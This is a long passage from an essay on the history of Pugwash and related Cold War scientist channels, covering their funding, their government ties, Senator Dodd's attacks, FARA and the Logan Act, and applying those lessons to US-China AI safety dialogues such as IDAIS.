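On 13 September, United Press International quoted Eaton as saying that his "Pugwash Scientists Conference" would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not let Chinese physicists into the United States. Leading newspapers ran the story the next day. A presidential election was under way, and several American scientists had already pulled out of the Moscow meeting because they feared attacks at home.

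The committee's three American members, Harrison Brown, Bentley Glass and Eugene Rabinowitch, replied in a public letter in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Rabinowitch edited. They acknowledged that Eaton had paid for three conferences in Canada and contributed to the one in Austria, but wrote that he had neither started the conferences nor chosen their topics. From then on he could not fund them and could attend only as a guest. The three also corrected his story about the venue, explaining that Soviet scientists had offered Moscow because every earlier conference had taken place in the West.

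The Moscow conference opened in late November. Its rules barred anyone from issuing publicity without consulting the committee, which kept Eaton quiet. Sachse argues that Pugwash could become a useful link between the two governments only on the conditions the Americans had insisted on. Kennedy's election three weeks earlier must have helped at least as much, since two of the Americans in Moscow were about to become his advisers. The break did not end the attacks, and Senator Dodd's 1961 report still emphasized Eaton.

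### What independence cost

The scientists had already tried once to do without Eaton. In the summer of 1959 they met in Baden, near Vienna, without his money or office staff. Rotblat judged the conference less effective than the earlier ones, "probably because of the lack of proper organization". The Americans and Soviets also quarrelled over the stalled test-ban negotiations. Better office support would not have prevented that, but good records matter most when people are misunderstanding each other. That August they were back at Pugwash, where the Eatons took care of everything.

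After the break, the American group struggled to replace his funding. Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, describes the group's finances. Its leaders estimated in 1963 that they needed $50,000 a year, but they usually had about half that. They applied to some thirty foundations that year, and at least 22 of the applications failed. In the autumn of 1965 they could count on about $17,400 to cover $26,450 of expenses. Bernard Feld, the physicist who led the fundraising, wrote that most of their old supporters were now giving to civil rights. Appeals to past participants brought in little, and in 1965 seventeen of them sent $25 each.

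Foundations could be demanding too. When the group asked the Ford Foundation to help pay for its 1961 conference in Vermont, Ford's representatives wanted more "reliable" people in charge than Rabinowitch. The group made no change and Ford paid anyway. Ford became a major donor in the mid-1960s, at one point giving about $20,000 a year. It was a much less embarrassing sponsor than the previous dominant one, but the group again relied heavily on a single donor. When Ford's grant was running out in 1972, Feld reported a "growing financial bind".

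The Americans did not keep to what they had announced, either. Their accounts for September 1962 include $1,200 from Eaton, and his wife gave $500 the following year. In January 1967 John Voss of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which was helping the group to raise money, asked Feld whether Eaton was among the "untouchables". Apparently he was not, because Voss then asked Eaton for $10,000 towards a conference in Ronneby, Sweden. Rubinson does not record whether Eaton paid. A critic who had found these entries could have accused the scientists of privately taking money from a sponsor they had publicly disowned, which would have been harder to answer than any accusation about Khrushchev.

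### The CIA scare of 1967

In February 1967, the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had for years secretly funded many kinds of private organisations, including student, academic and research groups. The agency had passed much of the money through foundations. American Pugwash, which had spent years trying not to look like a Soviet front, now also had to make sure that the CIA was not secretly funding it.

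Feld reassured his colleagues that the CIA's front foundations "were among the many which turned down our appeal for help". Rabinowitch was less certain and thought the group might once have received $3,500 from the Kaplan Fund, a New York charity, though perhaps before the fund began passing on CIA money. Congressman Wright Patman had publicly named the fund as a CIA conduit in 1964. If the group had kept a dated list of the donations it received and checked it then, Rabinowitch would not have had to rely on his memory three years later.

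The Americans also screened participants. Alexander Rich, a biophysicist in the group, recalled that they had once turned down someone "reported to be 100% subsidized by the C.I.A." Feld promised Rotblat that he would keep the list of American participants "clean". The chemist Linus Pauling claimed that Pugwash had received $100,000 from the CIA in 1961, but he had no evidence.

Feld's check worked only because journalists had already identified the fronts. The CIA hid its money by putting a respectable foundation between itself and the recipient. To catch that before journalists did, a treasurer would have had to ask where each foundation got its money.

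### Who pays for the AI channels

The Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, says it takes no money from corporate AI labs. Its largest known backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy, the couple's grant-making organisation (now called Coefficient Giving), recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513 for its work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's grant record *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for IDAIS in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

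About 72% of the money in these four grants therefore came from one couple, compared with Eaton's 42% of the American travel fund in 1958. The comparison is rough, because the forum may have other donors and its policy work goes beyond the meetings. Moskovitz and Tuna also have not used IDAIS to promote their own foreign policy. But if they stopped giving, the forum would have to replace a lot of money.

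These figures come from the donors. American charities have to publish their tax returns but can remove donors' names from the public copy, so naming them is voluntary. The Safe AI Forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent only in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Anyone who wanted to know who paid for the first three IDAIS meetings would therefore have to ask FAR.AI, whose chief executive now sits on the forum's board in a personal capacity.

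Hosts may also contribute. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government backing, was a partner for the 2025 meeting, and an Oxford University institute co-hosted the London meeting. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the London hosts but does not mention who paid. Even a host that provides only rooms and dinners is in effect a sponsor. If the Shanghai laboratory covered some of the costs in 2025, that was not improper, but the organisers would do better to disclose it before a congressional committee finds it.

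The promise to take no money from AI labs helps, but it does not rule out indirect ties. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. The Packard Foundation is also listed as a supporter of the *AI Safety Fund*, a research fund linked to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. Neither tie gives a company any control over IDAIS, but the organisers should have an answer ready because a hostile researcher could quickly find both.

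Funding for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks is harder to trace. Brookings publishes an annual list of donors grouped by gift size, but the list doesn't show who paid for a particular dialogue. Tsinghua is a public university, so it depends on the state regardless of who pays for travel.

### How each kind of sponsor can cause trouble

Wealthy individuals can decide quickly and will sometimes pay for secretaries as readily as for conferences. But their later conduct can become a political liability. An organiser can forbid a donor to speak for the meeting but cannot stop him from accepting a prize in Moscow. One remedy is to have someone else represent the project publicly. Ted Turner, the outspoken founder of CNN, set up NTI in 2001 with Sam Nunn, a former chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, so officials who distrusted Turner could deal with Nunn.

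A foundation with policy aims is a steadier funder, but critics may suspect it of paying for conclusions it has already reached. Open Philanthropy faced this complaint in 2023 over fellowships that placed AI specialists in congressional offices. An organiser can ask for a separate grant, designated in writing for the dialogue alone, and can refuse the foundation any say over who runs or attends the meetings. American Pugwash, for example, kept Rabinowitch in charge despite the Ford Foundation's objections.

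AI companies are the most awkward private sponsors because almost anything the scientists recommend will affect their business. If participants call for strict licensing, smaller firms will accuse the sponsor of trying to shut them out. If they call for cooperation with China, Congress will ask what the sponsor hopes to sell there. The Frontier Model Forum has an independent administrator, Meridian Prime, run its research fund. A similar arrangement would protect a dialogue from interference by its sponsor, but it would not prevent accusations of self-interest. A company can still contribute expertise by sending a knowledgeable engineer without funding the dialogue.

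Money from the scientists' own government helps them answer a charge of disloyalty, but not a charge that they are its puppets. The government can also withdraw it. In 1965, British diplomats learned that the State Department had considered cutting off funds for Pugwash if its meetings kept producing anti-Western statements. Money from the rival's government is riskier still, and is most safely used to pay for the rival's own participants. The Soviet Academy of Sciences contributed to Pugwash's international office in London, but only $3,000 of its 1964 gift was in Western currency, and the office could not use most of the 5,000 roubles that made up the rest.

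Universities attract less attention, and talking to foreign colleagues is part of their normal work. American universities have had to report large foreign gifts to the federal government since 1986, so critics can check some of their income from China. Administrators who depend on federal research grants may get nervous early.

A host in a third country can avoid American visa problems and spare each side from accepting the other's hospitality, but people may still question the host's loyalties. In 1958, Eaton complained to Rotblat that American agencies were spreading false information about foreign participants, including a claim that Hans Thirring, the physicist who had helped secure the Austrian money, was a Soviet agent.

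### When the Foreign Agents Registration Act applies

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938, mainly to expose Nazi propaganda. In July 2026, House Republicans wrote to the Justice Department to ask whether some AI advocates should register under it. Whether the organiser of a dialogue should register depends much less on whether foreign money is involved than on what the foreigners ask for and what the organiser then does in the United States.

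Any organisation based abroad, not just a government, is a "foreign principal", so Oxford qualifies as well as Tsinghua. An organiser can become its agent by acting at its request, even without being under its control. In a 1982 case about an Irish republican fundraising group, a federal appeals court held that a "request" falls between a command and a plea. A Chinese professor who says over dinner that Congress ought to fund AI safety has not made anyone an agent, but if his university asks the American organiser to take that message to named senators and the organiser agrees, the organiser may well have become the university's agent.

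Payment is neither necessary nor sufficient to make someone a foreign agent. An unpaid volunteer can be an agent, and a charity that accepts a foreign grant but decides for itself how to use it may not be one. Someone who acts at the request of an American group can also count as an agent if a foreign principal supplies most of that group's funds.

The agent must also do certain kinds of work inside the United States, which include representing the principal before officials, raising or spending money on its behalf, and political activity, meaning attempts to change American policy or public opinion about it. The exemption for academic and scientific work is narrow, because the Justice Department's regulations withdraw it from anyone who also does political work for the foreign principal. The London meeting of IDAIS ended with a declaration urging states to prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks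 and biological misuse. An American who signed it out of conviction and later defended it before Congress would not need to register for that reason alone. Someone who lobbied for it at the request of a foreign co-host would need legal advice on whether to register.

Wilful violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act can bring up to five years in prison. In February 2025, then Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, but a later attorney general can reverse that policy. An organiser who is unsure whether the act applies can ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion before accepting foreign money.

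### Checking a sample budget

Suppose an American non-profit wants to spend $400,000 to bring 24 American and Chinese scientists to Singapore for three days. The donors and amounts here are invented.

| Source | First draft | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation that also funds AI policy campaigns | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| Technology investor | $60,000 | None |
| AI company | $50,000 | None |
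| Singapore university, in rooms and meals | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Chinese university, for its scientists' travel | $40,000 | Pays directly |
| American university, in staff time | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Second foundation | None | $110,000 |
| Total | $400,000 | $360,000 |

The largest listed donor provides 40% of the funding. The organiser asks where the foundation gets its money and learns that nearly all of it comes from the investor, so one fortune pays for 55% of the meeting. The investor also wants to give the opening speech. The organiser declines the investor's $60,000 and keeps the foundation's grant, on written terms that give the foundation no say over the participants or the statement.

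The AI company wants to see the draft statement before publication, so the organiser refuses its money but invites one of its engineers to a technical session.

The Chinese university's offer comes with a letter asking the non-profit to present the results to Congress. If the non-profit agreed, it could become the university's agent and lose the scientific exemption. The organiser has the university withdraw the request and pay its own scientists' fares directly. American participants can still brief Congress, as long as they decide for themselves whether to do so and what to say.

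The meeting now costs the non-profit $360,000, and it is $110,000 short. The first foundation could probably cover the gap, but it would then be paying 75% of the cost. Shrinking the meeting to fit the available $250,000 would still leave the foundation paying 64%. If a second foundation with separate money covered the gap, the first foundation's share would fall to 44%. Finding one could take a year, to judge by how many foundations turned down American Pugwash, and the organiser should not save money in the meantime by cutting the staff who take the notes. If the first foundation then withdrew under attack, the other sources would still provide $200,000, enough for a meeting of about a dozen people.

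Before the meeting, the organiser publishes every contribution with its amount and purpose, and says who chose the participants. The Chinese university's $40,000 belongs on the list even though it never passed through the non-profit's accounts, because a critic who found it later would ask why it was missing.

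## Deciding how close to stand to one's own government

Once a meeting is funded, the organiser has to decide what to tell the government at home and what to ask of it. Officials who know the participating scientists can vouch for them, but the scientists may begin to sound like officials if they take advice from them. American scientists tried several arrangements with Washington in the 1960s, with very different results.

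### Senator Dodd's two reports

The most serious attack on American Pugwash was *The Pugwash Conferences* (1961), a 139-page staff analysis from the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee. Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, released it at the end of May. The Federation of American Scientists, which was then campaigning for a federal disarmament agency, reprinted the analysis's fifteen conclusions in a newsletter later that year.

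Dodd's staff objected to almost everything about the conferences. They wrote that some founders had supported communist causes, that one, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a leading French communist, and that Eaton had provided funding. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, which answered to the party, had chosen the Soviet delegates, some of whom held high rank in the party or the military establishment. The staff accused these delegates of pressing for unanimity and using the meetings to discredit American nuclear policy. They also complained of a "veil of secrecy" over the proceedings, honours Moscow had given some American participants, and the presence of delegations from communist countries that Washington did not recognise.

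Much of this was true. Soviet delegates carried party instructions. China, one of the unrecognised countries, had sent the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, and Gordon Barrett's chapter in Kraft and Sachse describes how Chinese foreign-relations officials selected, prepared and debriefed him. But the staff had little evidence for their most damaging claim, that the Soviets had misled the Americans. Paul Rubinson, in the same book, found that Dodd's sources were merely favourable accounts of Pugwash in left-wing publications such as the *Daily Worker*, the American communist newspaper. Communist approval of a meeting suggests that communists found it useful, but does not show that anybody deceived the Americans who went.

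Dodd's staff also thought the Soviet delegates had far more political, diplomatic and military experience than the Americans, who came only as individual scientists. The American scientists could have responded by sending people who knew their own government's policy better. The staff conceded that their complaint about enforced unanimity might not apply to the Moscow conference of late 1960, which two of Kennedy's future advisers attended.

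On 18 June, Eaton wrote to Russell, Rotblat and others that Senator Dodd had repeated his charges on Cleveland television the night before, according to *Record Detail for 117528* in BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence.

Dodd did Pugwash little damage at first. Kennedy had been president for four months, and his science adviser, Wiesner, had been in Moscow. Officials could not have treated Pugwash as disloyal without believing the same of Wiesner. The Vermont conferences went ahead later that year. In 1962 Senator Jennings Randolph, a West Virginia Democrat, praised Pugwash in Congress and endorsed its latest statement on disarmament.

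The subcommittee's staff returned to the subject in *Pugwash Conferences Revisited* (1964), which covered the conferences up to October 1964 and Soviet attempts to influence their work on disarmament. By then Lyndon Johnson was president, and his staff had turned Pugwash away.

### Wiesner in the White House

Wiesner had been passing news from Pugwash to the government since before Kennedy's election. He belonged to the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), which Eisenhower set up in 1957. After the Lac Beauport conference in 1958, Wiesner told the committee and the president that a nuclear test ban would not endanger the United States, because no amount of Soviet testing would make American weapons less valuable. Under Kennedy he no longer needed anyone to pass on what he heard from Soviet scientists. Carl Kaysen, another Kennedy official, remembered him as "a driving force" behind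 the test-ban negotiations.

Kennedy and Khrushchev had other reasons to want a treaty, above all the fright of the Cuban missile crisis. Wiesner's Soviet contacts probably helped along one that both leaders had come to want.

Wiesner's ties to Pugwash became a liability when the Senate examined the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Conservative senators revived Dodd's charges and accused Soviet scientists of "lying" to Wiesner in Moscow while their government was planning nuclear tests. The suspicion was reasonable, because the Soviet Union had resumed testing in 1961, but the scientists may not have known their government's plans. Secretary of State Dean Rusk replied that the treaty did not rest on trust. He could therefore defend it without vouching for the Soviet scientists' honesty, and the Senate approved it.

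Kennedy sent greetings to the conferences, but British diplomats reported before the 1963 meeting in Dubrovnik that his officials hoped the scientists would replace disarmament with a less controversial topic, such as Third World development. Changing the topic would have avoided most criticism, but it would also have removed much of the scientists' reason to meet.

### Why Johnson kept his distance

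Johnson continued the greetings at first, sending one to a conference in India in January 1964. On 13 September, Wiesner and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty cabled from a conference in Karlovy Vary, Czechoslovakia, to ask for another. McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, answered that Pugwash would survive without the "banality" of a "repeated official blessing from on high". A State Department official had been franker in a handwritten note to Bundy, writing that a message might hurt the president in an election year "because of congressional criticisms of Pugwashery".

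Johnson feared Dodd, whose Senate career he had helped advance. In 1965 he said he would be "destroyed" if Dodd ever accused him of being soft on communism. Yet Rubinson found no remarks about Pugwash in the *Congressional Record* for 1963 or 1964. The official may have been thinking of the 1961 report, or may have heard that Dodd's staff were preparing another, but the danger to Johnson was small. He won the election by a landslide and still refused. In December 1965 he sent nothing to a conference in Addis Ababa on science in developing countries. Feld, who led American Pugwash, pointed out that the subject was hardly controversial.

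A general dislike of scientists' advice on foreign policy explains these later refusals better. Johnson wanted science to serve his domestic programme, the Great Society, and he also listened less to PSAC, the White House's own committee. PSAC sponsored no conferences with communists, so fear of Dodd can hardly explain its decline.

The Vietnam War helps explain why relations never recovered, but it came too late to explain the first refusal, because Johnson did not send combat troops until March 1965. Scientists at the conferences, including Western ones, increasingly criticised the war, and Russell, once honorary chairman of Pugwash, promoted a mock trial of the president. In 1967 Alexander Rich worried that Russell's activities would make it harder for the American group to get letters of recommendation from senators.

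Johnson also needed the scientists less than Kennedy had. He and Khrushchev exchanged confidential messages during 1964, which Khrushchev called "our dialogue", according to a State Department history. Feld later said that Pugwash had seemed less interesting during détente because there were so many other channels.

Johnson probably first refused to send a greeting out of caution before an election. His opinion of scientists, and then the war, kept him from relenting. The greeting itself had been of little value, but because the scientists had asked for one, Johnson could refuse, and its absence worried people. Rotblat feared that a second refusal would look like "a withdrawal of support for Pugwash by the establishment".

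### Briefings without a representative

The State Department kept talking to the scientists after the White House had stopped greeting them. In February 1965, British diplomats learned that the department briefed American participants "discreetly" before Pugwash conferences but sent no official representative, so that it could more easily "disown the conclusions of a particularly unsatisfactory meeting".

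This suited both sides up to a point. Participants learned what their government was thinking and could avoid wasting their Soviet colleagues' time on ideas Washington had already rejected. They could also truthfully say that they represented only themselves. The department received the conference papers from Feld and could find out how the Soviets reacted to an idea without proposing it itself. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who urged Feld to take the department's complaints seriously, thought Pugwash was most useful as a set of "informal sounding boards" for ideas that officials were discussing but had not yet adopted.

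The arrangement favored the department, though. Officials could use the results if a meeting went well and deny any connection if it went badly. The scientists could not deny their involvement, and a briefing that nobody would acknowledge gave them no political protection. Officials also came to expect something in return. They were already angry about conference statements that they considered pro-Soviet, and Feld felt that they were treating the 1965 conference in Venice as a test. He told Rabinowitch afterwards that he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" there than he normally would. Nobody had ordered him to, but he knew what officials wanted and did not want to alienate them.

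European suspicions of the American group therefore had some basis. In 1963 the British Foreign Office, which was looking to Washington for guidance on Pugwash, asked whether the Americans planned to plant official views at the Dubrovnik conference. There is no sign that they did. Feld welcomed suggestions from the State Department but said he would be "vastly disturbed" if the department began to use Pugwash as a front for official policy. That is a sensible limit, but his experience in Venice suggests that it is hard to notice when one is crossing it.

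### The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group

Some of the same scientists also belonged to the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group (SADS), a smaller group that stood much closer to the government. It was much like the small, unofficial talks that Szilard had proposed in 1958. It grew out of friendships from Pugwash, but the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the American side. The Academy's *RG XXI-B*, a guide to the group's papers, dates the first efforts to organise it to 1961. Doty took over as chair in 1963, the year the Ford Foundation began funding it. His Soviet counterpart was Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy.

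The first joint session was held off the record in Cambridge over two weeks in June 1964 and covered international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. After 1965 the Americans left most discussion with the Soviets to Pugwash for a time, but the two sides met in Moscow in December 1967 and several more times until 1975, when the Ford grant ran out. The National Academy of Sciences later started an arms control committee that did similar work.

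#### Who belonged to it

Seven Americans went to Moscow in December 1967. Six of them had advised the White House or worked for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon, according to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*.

| American participant | Position | Link to government |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Doty | Professor of chemistry, Harvard | Former member of PSAC |
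| Jerome Wiesner | Provost, Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | Kennedy's science adviser |
| Franklin Long | Professor of chemistry, Cornell | Member of PSAC |
| Jack Ruina | Vice-president, MIT | Former head of the Institute for Defense Analyses |
| George Rathjens | Division director, Institute for Defense Analyses | Defence research |
| Henry Kissinger | Professor of government, Harvard | White House consultant |
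| Benjamin Brown | Head of a fellows programme, Harvard | None listed |

The Soviet side was even more official. Its ten participants included a lieutenant general who was deputy chief of the commission that oversaw the arms industry. Its observers included a colonel general responsible for disarmament on the General Staff, a first deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel. Dodd's staff had described this kind of Soviet delegation in 1961, but they could no longer have said that the Americans lacked political experience.

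#### What officials told the group

In October 1967, Doty wrote to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, that the group had "always kept Washington closely informed" and had benefited from briefings there (Doty 1967). It had regular contacts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the State Department and the Pentagon. The Pentagon contact, John McNaughton, had died in a plane crash that summer, and Doty needed a replacement. He also asked how to keep future meetings free of anything contrary to American interests. He reported that Moscow had suggested that official talks on missiles probably could not begin until after the 1968 American election, but that scientists could start on technical questions at once.

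On 5 December the group went to Washington for a briefing, which one of the Americans recorded in *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967). Most of the Russia specialists there thought the best result would be bringing the Soviets into official talks. Officials listed Soviet weapons they were curious about, including mobile missiles and a mysterious defence system near Tallinn. They also suggested answers to awkward questions. For instance, if the Soviets brought up American missiles with several warheads, the scientists could properly say that these were a response to uncertainty about Soviet defences.

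The group then saw Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official who had been ambassador to Moscow. He advised them to stop using the word "freeze", which had a bad reputation. He also preferred that they have no formal link with the American embassy and find any interpreter they needed elsewhere. The scientists asked whether they could take to Moscow the results of some American research near the Kuril Islands, part of a programme for detecting nuclear tests. Kohler thought this a poor idea and said the government should deliver the data first. It would try to do so before they left, so that they could discuss the delivery and press for more such exchanges.

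A Soviet critic who had read these notes could fairly have said that the Americans were bringing their government's questions and some of its answers. Their Soviet hosts can hardly have been shocked, given who was sitting on their own side. The briefings did not stop Wiesner and Rathjens from publicly opposing President Nixon's plan for a missile defence system in 1969. Kohler's distinction between discussing data and delivering it still seems good, because a scientist who delivers something for the government becomes its messenger.

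Kohler treated Pugwash differently. Three days after he briefed the study group, he wrote to Rabinowitch to complain that a statement from the latest Pugwash conference was "one-sided". Some of the scientists he had just helped were also prominent in Pugwash, so he cannot have objected to unofficial talks with the Soviets. The study group, however, published no joint statements that Moscow could quote. Rubinson concludes that American Pugwash gave up influence to keep its political independence, but the study group's case suggests that publicity mattered at least as much, since officials tolerated a good deal of independent opinion when it stayed private.

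#### The argument about missile defence

The group's best claim to have influenced policy concerns anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Many American scientists thought a large ABM system would make both countries less safe. If one country could stop some of the other's missiles, the other would build more to get through. In a crisis, each side would also have a reason to attack first, since its defences would then have to stop only the missiles that survived its attack. This reasoning was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose military still planned to strike first if it saw an attack coming.

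A US official raised the matter with Moscow before the scientists did. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's account of a lunch in January 1964, before the study group's first session. At the lunch, William Foster, head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested that both countries give up the idea of a major ABM system, which would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

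The scientists could add time and repetition. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* weighs the evidence, much of it from the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 and more sympathetic by the end of the year. Two Americans who knew him credited the informal meetings in between. By the December 1967 meeting, Soviet generals were hearing the argument directly. Doty had warned the Soviets before that meeting that politics and technology were driving both countries into "a new round in the strategic arms race".

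In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each of them to two missile-defense sites. Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet leaders needed the scientists' argument to persuade them or that they had lost faith in the technology and would have agreed anyway. There is very little direct evidence of what Soviet scientists told their leaders. The treaty may have been a large success for the study group, but a sponsor should not promise to repeat it.

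#### Whether it drew fewer attacks

Rubinson's history of the attacks on American Pugwash mentions no attacks on the study group. This is only weak evidence that the group escaped attack, because his subject was Pugwash, but it would be surprising if a senator had attacked the group as loudly as Dodd attacked the conferences. The group was small and well connected, had nothing to do with Eaton, and gave newspapers little to write about.

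The group also prepared for exposure. Its files include a draft press release from 1964 and a "stand-by statement" from May 1966, shortly before a meeting in New Delhi. Members planned a meeting around Senator Joseph Tydings, a Maryland Democrat, that November. A private group is better prepared for a reporter's call if it already has a public explanation and has told at least one friendly legislator what it does.

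The study group's access still depended on particular people, as Doty found when McNaughton died, and a critic who learned of the group could easily have attacked its secrecy. The physicist Richard Garwin wrote in 1967 that the Pugwash conferences had "accomplished almost nothing", though he allowed that they had educated some very important people. He also went to Moscow with the study group, as he recalled in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. The open meetings brought many scientists into contact, and a few of them could argue at length in the private meetings.

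### The Logan Act

An American who discusses policy with a rival's representatives may be told that this is a crime under the Logan Act. Congress passed the act in 1799 after George Logan, a Quaker doctor from Philadelphia, went to Paris on his own initiative to try to prevent a war with France. It applies to American citizens who deal with a foreign government, or with its officers or agents, "without authority of the United States" and with the intent to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American measures. The maximum prison sentence is three years.

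Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act. Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, was indicted in 1803 for writing a newspaper article in favour of a separate western nation allied to France. Jonas Levy, a merchant, was indicted in 1852 for urging Mexico's president to reject a treaty with the United States. Neither man stood trial, so nobody has ever been convicted under the act.

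Prosecutors have good reasons not to use the Logan Act. They would have to prove what the defendant intended, and nobody has settled what counts as authority or as a measure of the United States. In 1964 a federal judge remarked that this vague wording probably made the act unconstitutional. The government would also be punishing speech, so a court could easily strike the act down in the first serious prosecution.

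Politicians still cite the Logan Act against opponents. Ronald Reagan did so in 1984 over Jesse Jackson's trips abroad, as did Donald Trump in 2019 over John Kerry's contacts with Iranian officials. The accusation carries no risk for the accuser, sounds more serious than a complaint about judgement, and is hard to disprove when no court is going to hear the case.

For AI scientists, the risk under the Logan Act depends on whom they meet and what they are trying to achieve. A Tsinghua professor speaking for himself is probably not an agent of the Chinese government, but a professor who chairs a state committee might be. Comparing ways to test a model for dangerous behaviour has nothing to do with a dispute between the two countries, but advising Chinese officials on how to get Washington to lift its chip restrictions plainly does. Anyone planning to give such advice should see a lawyer first.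 The Americans in the study group tried to change Soviet policy on missile defence. If anyone had accused them of violating the Act, they could have pointed to three government departments that knew about their work and had helped them prepare.

### Choosing an arrangement for AI talks

The organiser of an American-Chinese AI channel can choose among five degrees of contact with Washington.

| Arrangement | Cover at home | Dependence on government |
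|---|---|---|
| No contact | Participants can show that nobody directs them, but no official can vouch for them | None |
| Notice of the meeting, its subject and its participants | A dated letter answers the charge of secrecy | Slight, unless officials object |
| Briefing before and debriefing after | Officials know the participants and may defend them | Participants may start to say what officials want to hear |
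| Officials in the room in a personal capacity (Track 1.5) | Officials can testify to what people said | An administration can end the talks by keeping its people at home |
| Formal mandate | As strong as the government's own support | Participants negotiate for the government and follow its instructions |

Having no contact with one's own government may be adequate for a purely technical workshop, but it is a poor choice for talks closer to policy, even if it looks safest to scientists who fear being controlled. Participants who do not know what their government has proposed may undercut it by accident. This risk is current because Washington and Beijing are discussing an AI incident channel and the testing of new models.

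Notifying the government has almost no drawbacks. The organiser writes to the responsible officials, says who is meeting whom and why, and asks whether they have any concerns. The letter should not ask for approval, because going ahead after a refusal would mean defying the government, and a reply might never come. It should go to more than one department, because responsibility for the official AI dialogue has already moved once. Copying in the senior Republican and Democrat on a relevant congressional committee makes it harder for either party to claim later that it wasn't told.

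Briefing and debriefing suit most channels that hope to influence policy, if the participants settle the terms in advance. They can accept information about American policy and questions from officials, while remaining free to disagree. They should refuse to deliver messages or documents. They should also tell their Chinese counterparts that they talk to the American government, which the Chinese will assume anyway, and agree on what they will report. Officials usually need only a debriefing that covers the arguments without naming who made them, which also protects a Chinese scientist who has said something the Chinese government would dislike.

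Suppose some scientists are drawing up a severity scale for AI incidents. An official tells them that Washington would like to know whether the Chinese would count a model's failed attempt to escape its controls as an incident. The scientists can ask, because they need the answer for their own work. The official then asks them to give the Chinese a draft American proposal. They should decline, as Kohler would have advised, and suggest that the Treasury send it. Once the Chinese have the draft, the scientists can tell both governments what they think is wrong with it.

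Officials can be useful at the talks when the scientists' ideas are nearly ready for governments to adopt, as Soviet officials were in Moscow in 1967. Before that stage, they tend to make people careful. Chinese participants may be unable to speak freely in front of an American official, even one attending in a personal capacity, and the Americans may hesitate to criticise their own government's policy. One solution is to invite officials only for the last day.

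Governments rarely offer scientists a formal mandate, and scientists should hesitate to accept one. A mandate would turn the channel into official (Track 1) diplomacy and remove any doubt about authority under the Logan Act, but the scientists could no longer explore ideas their government had not approved. It would also tie them to one administration. Specialists who want to help official negotiators can join the delegation as technical advisers and leave the unofficial channel to colleagues who have no such role.

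## Explaining the purpose and choosing who explains it

An organiser who has settled relations with the government still has to explain the purpose of the talks to everybody else. Congressional staff will look for signs of disloyalty in the explanation, and Chinese officials for signs of a trap. The choice of speaker also matters, because a sentence that sounds naive from a peace campaigner may sound shrewd from a retired general.

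### How Pugwash talked about peace

The word "peace" gave Pugwash the most trouble because Moscow had made it a slogan. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, was also president of the World Peace Council, which followed the Soviet line. In 1951 the House Committee on Un-American Activities published a report on what it called the communist "peace" offensive. Pugwash's leaders knew how the word sounded in the West and used it carefully, as Kraft and Sachse describe. They were less guarded among themselves. In a memo for the Continuing Committee's first meeting, in December 1957, Rotblat expressed the hope that Pugwash would become a "strong force for peace".

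In public they presented themselves as politically neutral experts who shared a "common language of science". They recruited from both left and right, which gave them allies in government such as Wiesner, but Kraft and Sachse conclude that professing neutrality did little to calm Western critics.

The scientists' claim to be neutral was hard to prove. Whenever a conference statement criticised American policy more than Soviet policy, critics could treat it as proof of bias, even if the scientists believed every word. Senator Dodd and his allies also did not want American scientists to be neutral between the United States and the Soviet Union, so a scientist who told them he took neither side confirmed their complaint. The claim was more useful abroad, since Soviet scientists could hardly have attended a conference that advertised itself as good for American security.

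### The argument from American security

Presidential science advisers argued for arms control on the grounds that it would make the United States safer. In April 1958 James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, reported his committee's view that a halt to nuclear testing would preserve an American technical lead for a few years. A senator could accept that argument without trusting the Soviets or caring what scientists thought about peace.

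Other experts could dispute the advisers' case. Edward Teller, who had helped to design the hydrogen bomb, told senators in 1963 that the test ban treaty would weaken American defences. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff partly by promising to continue testing underground, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Teller's attack was serious, but the advisers could answer it with evidence about weapons, whereas Pugwash's leaders had no comparable evidence about their own motives.

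Arguing for a ban on security grounds, because it preserves the American lead, also gives the Soviets a reason to refuse it. Killian was advising a president in confidence, but the organiser of a dialogue should expect the counterparts to read whatever American journalists and legislators have been told.

### Five reasons for AI talks

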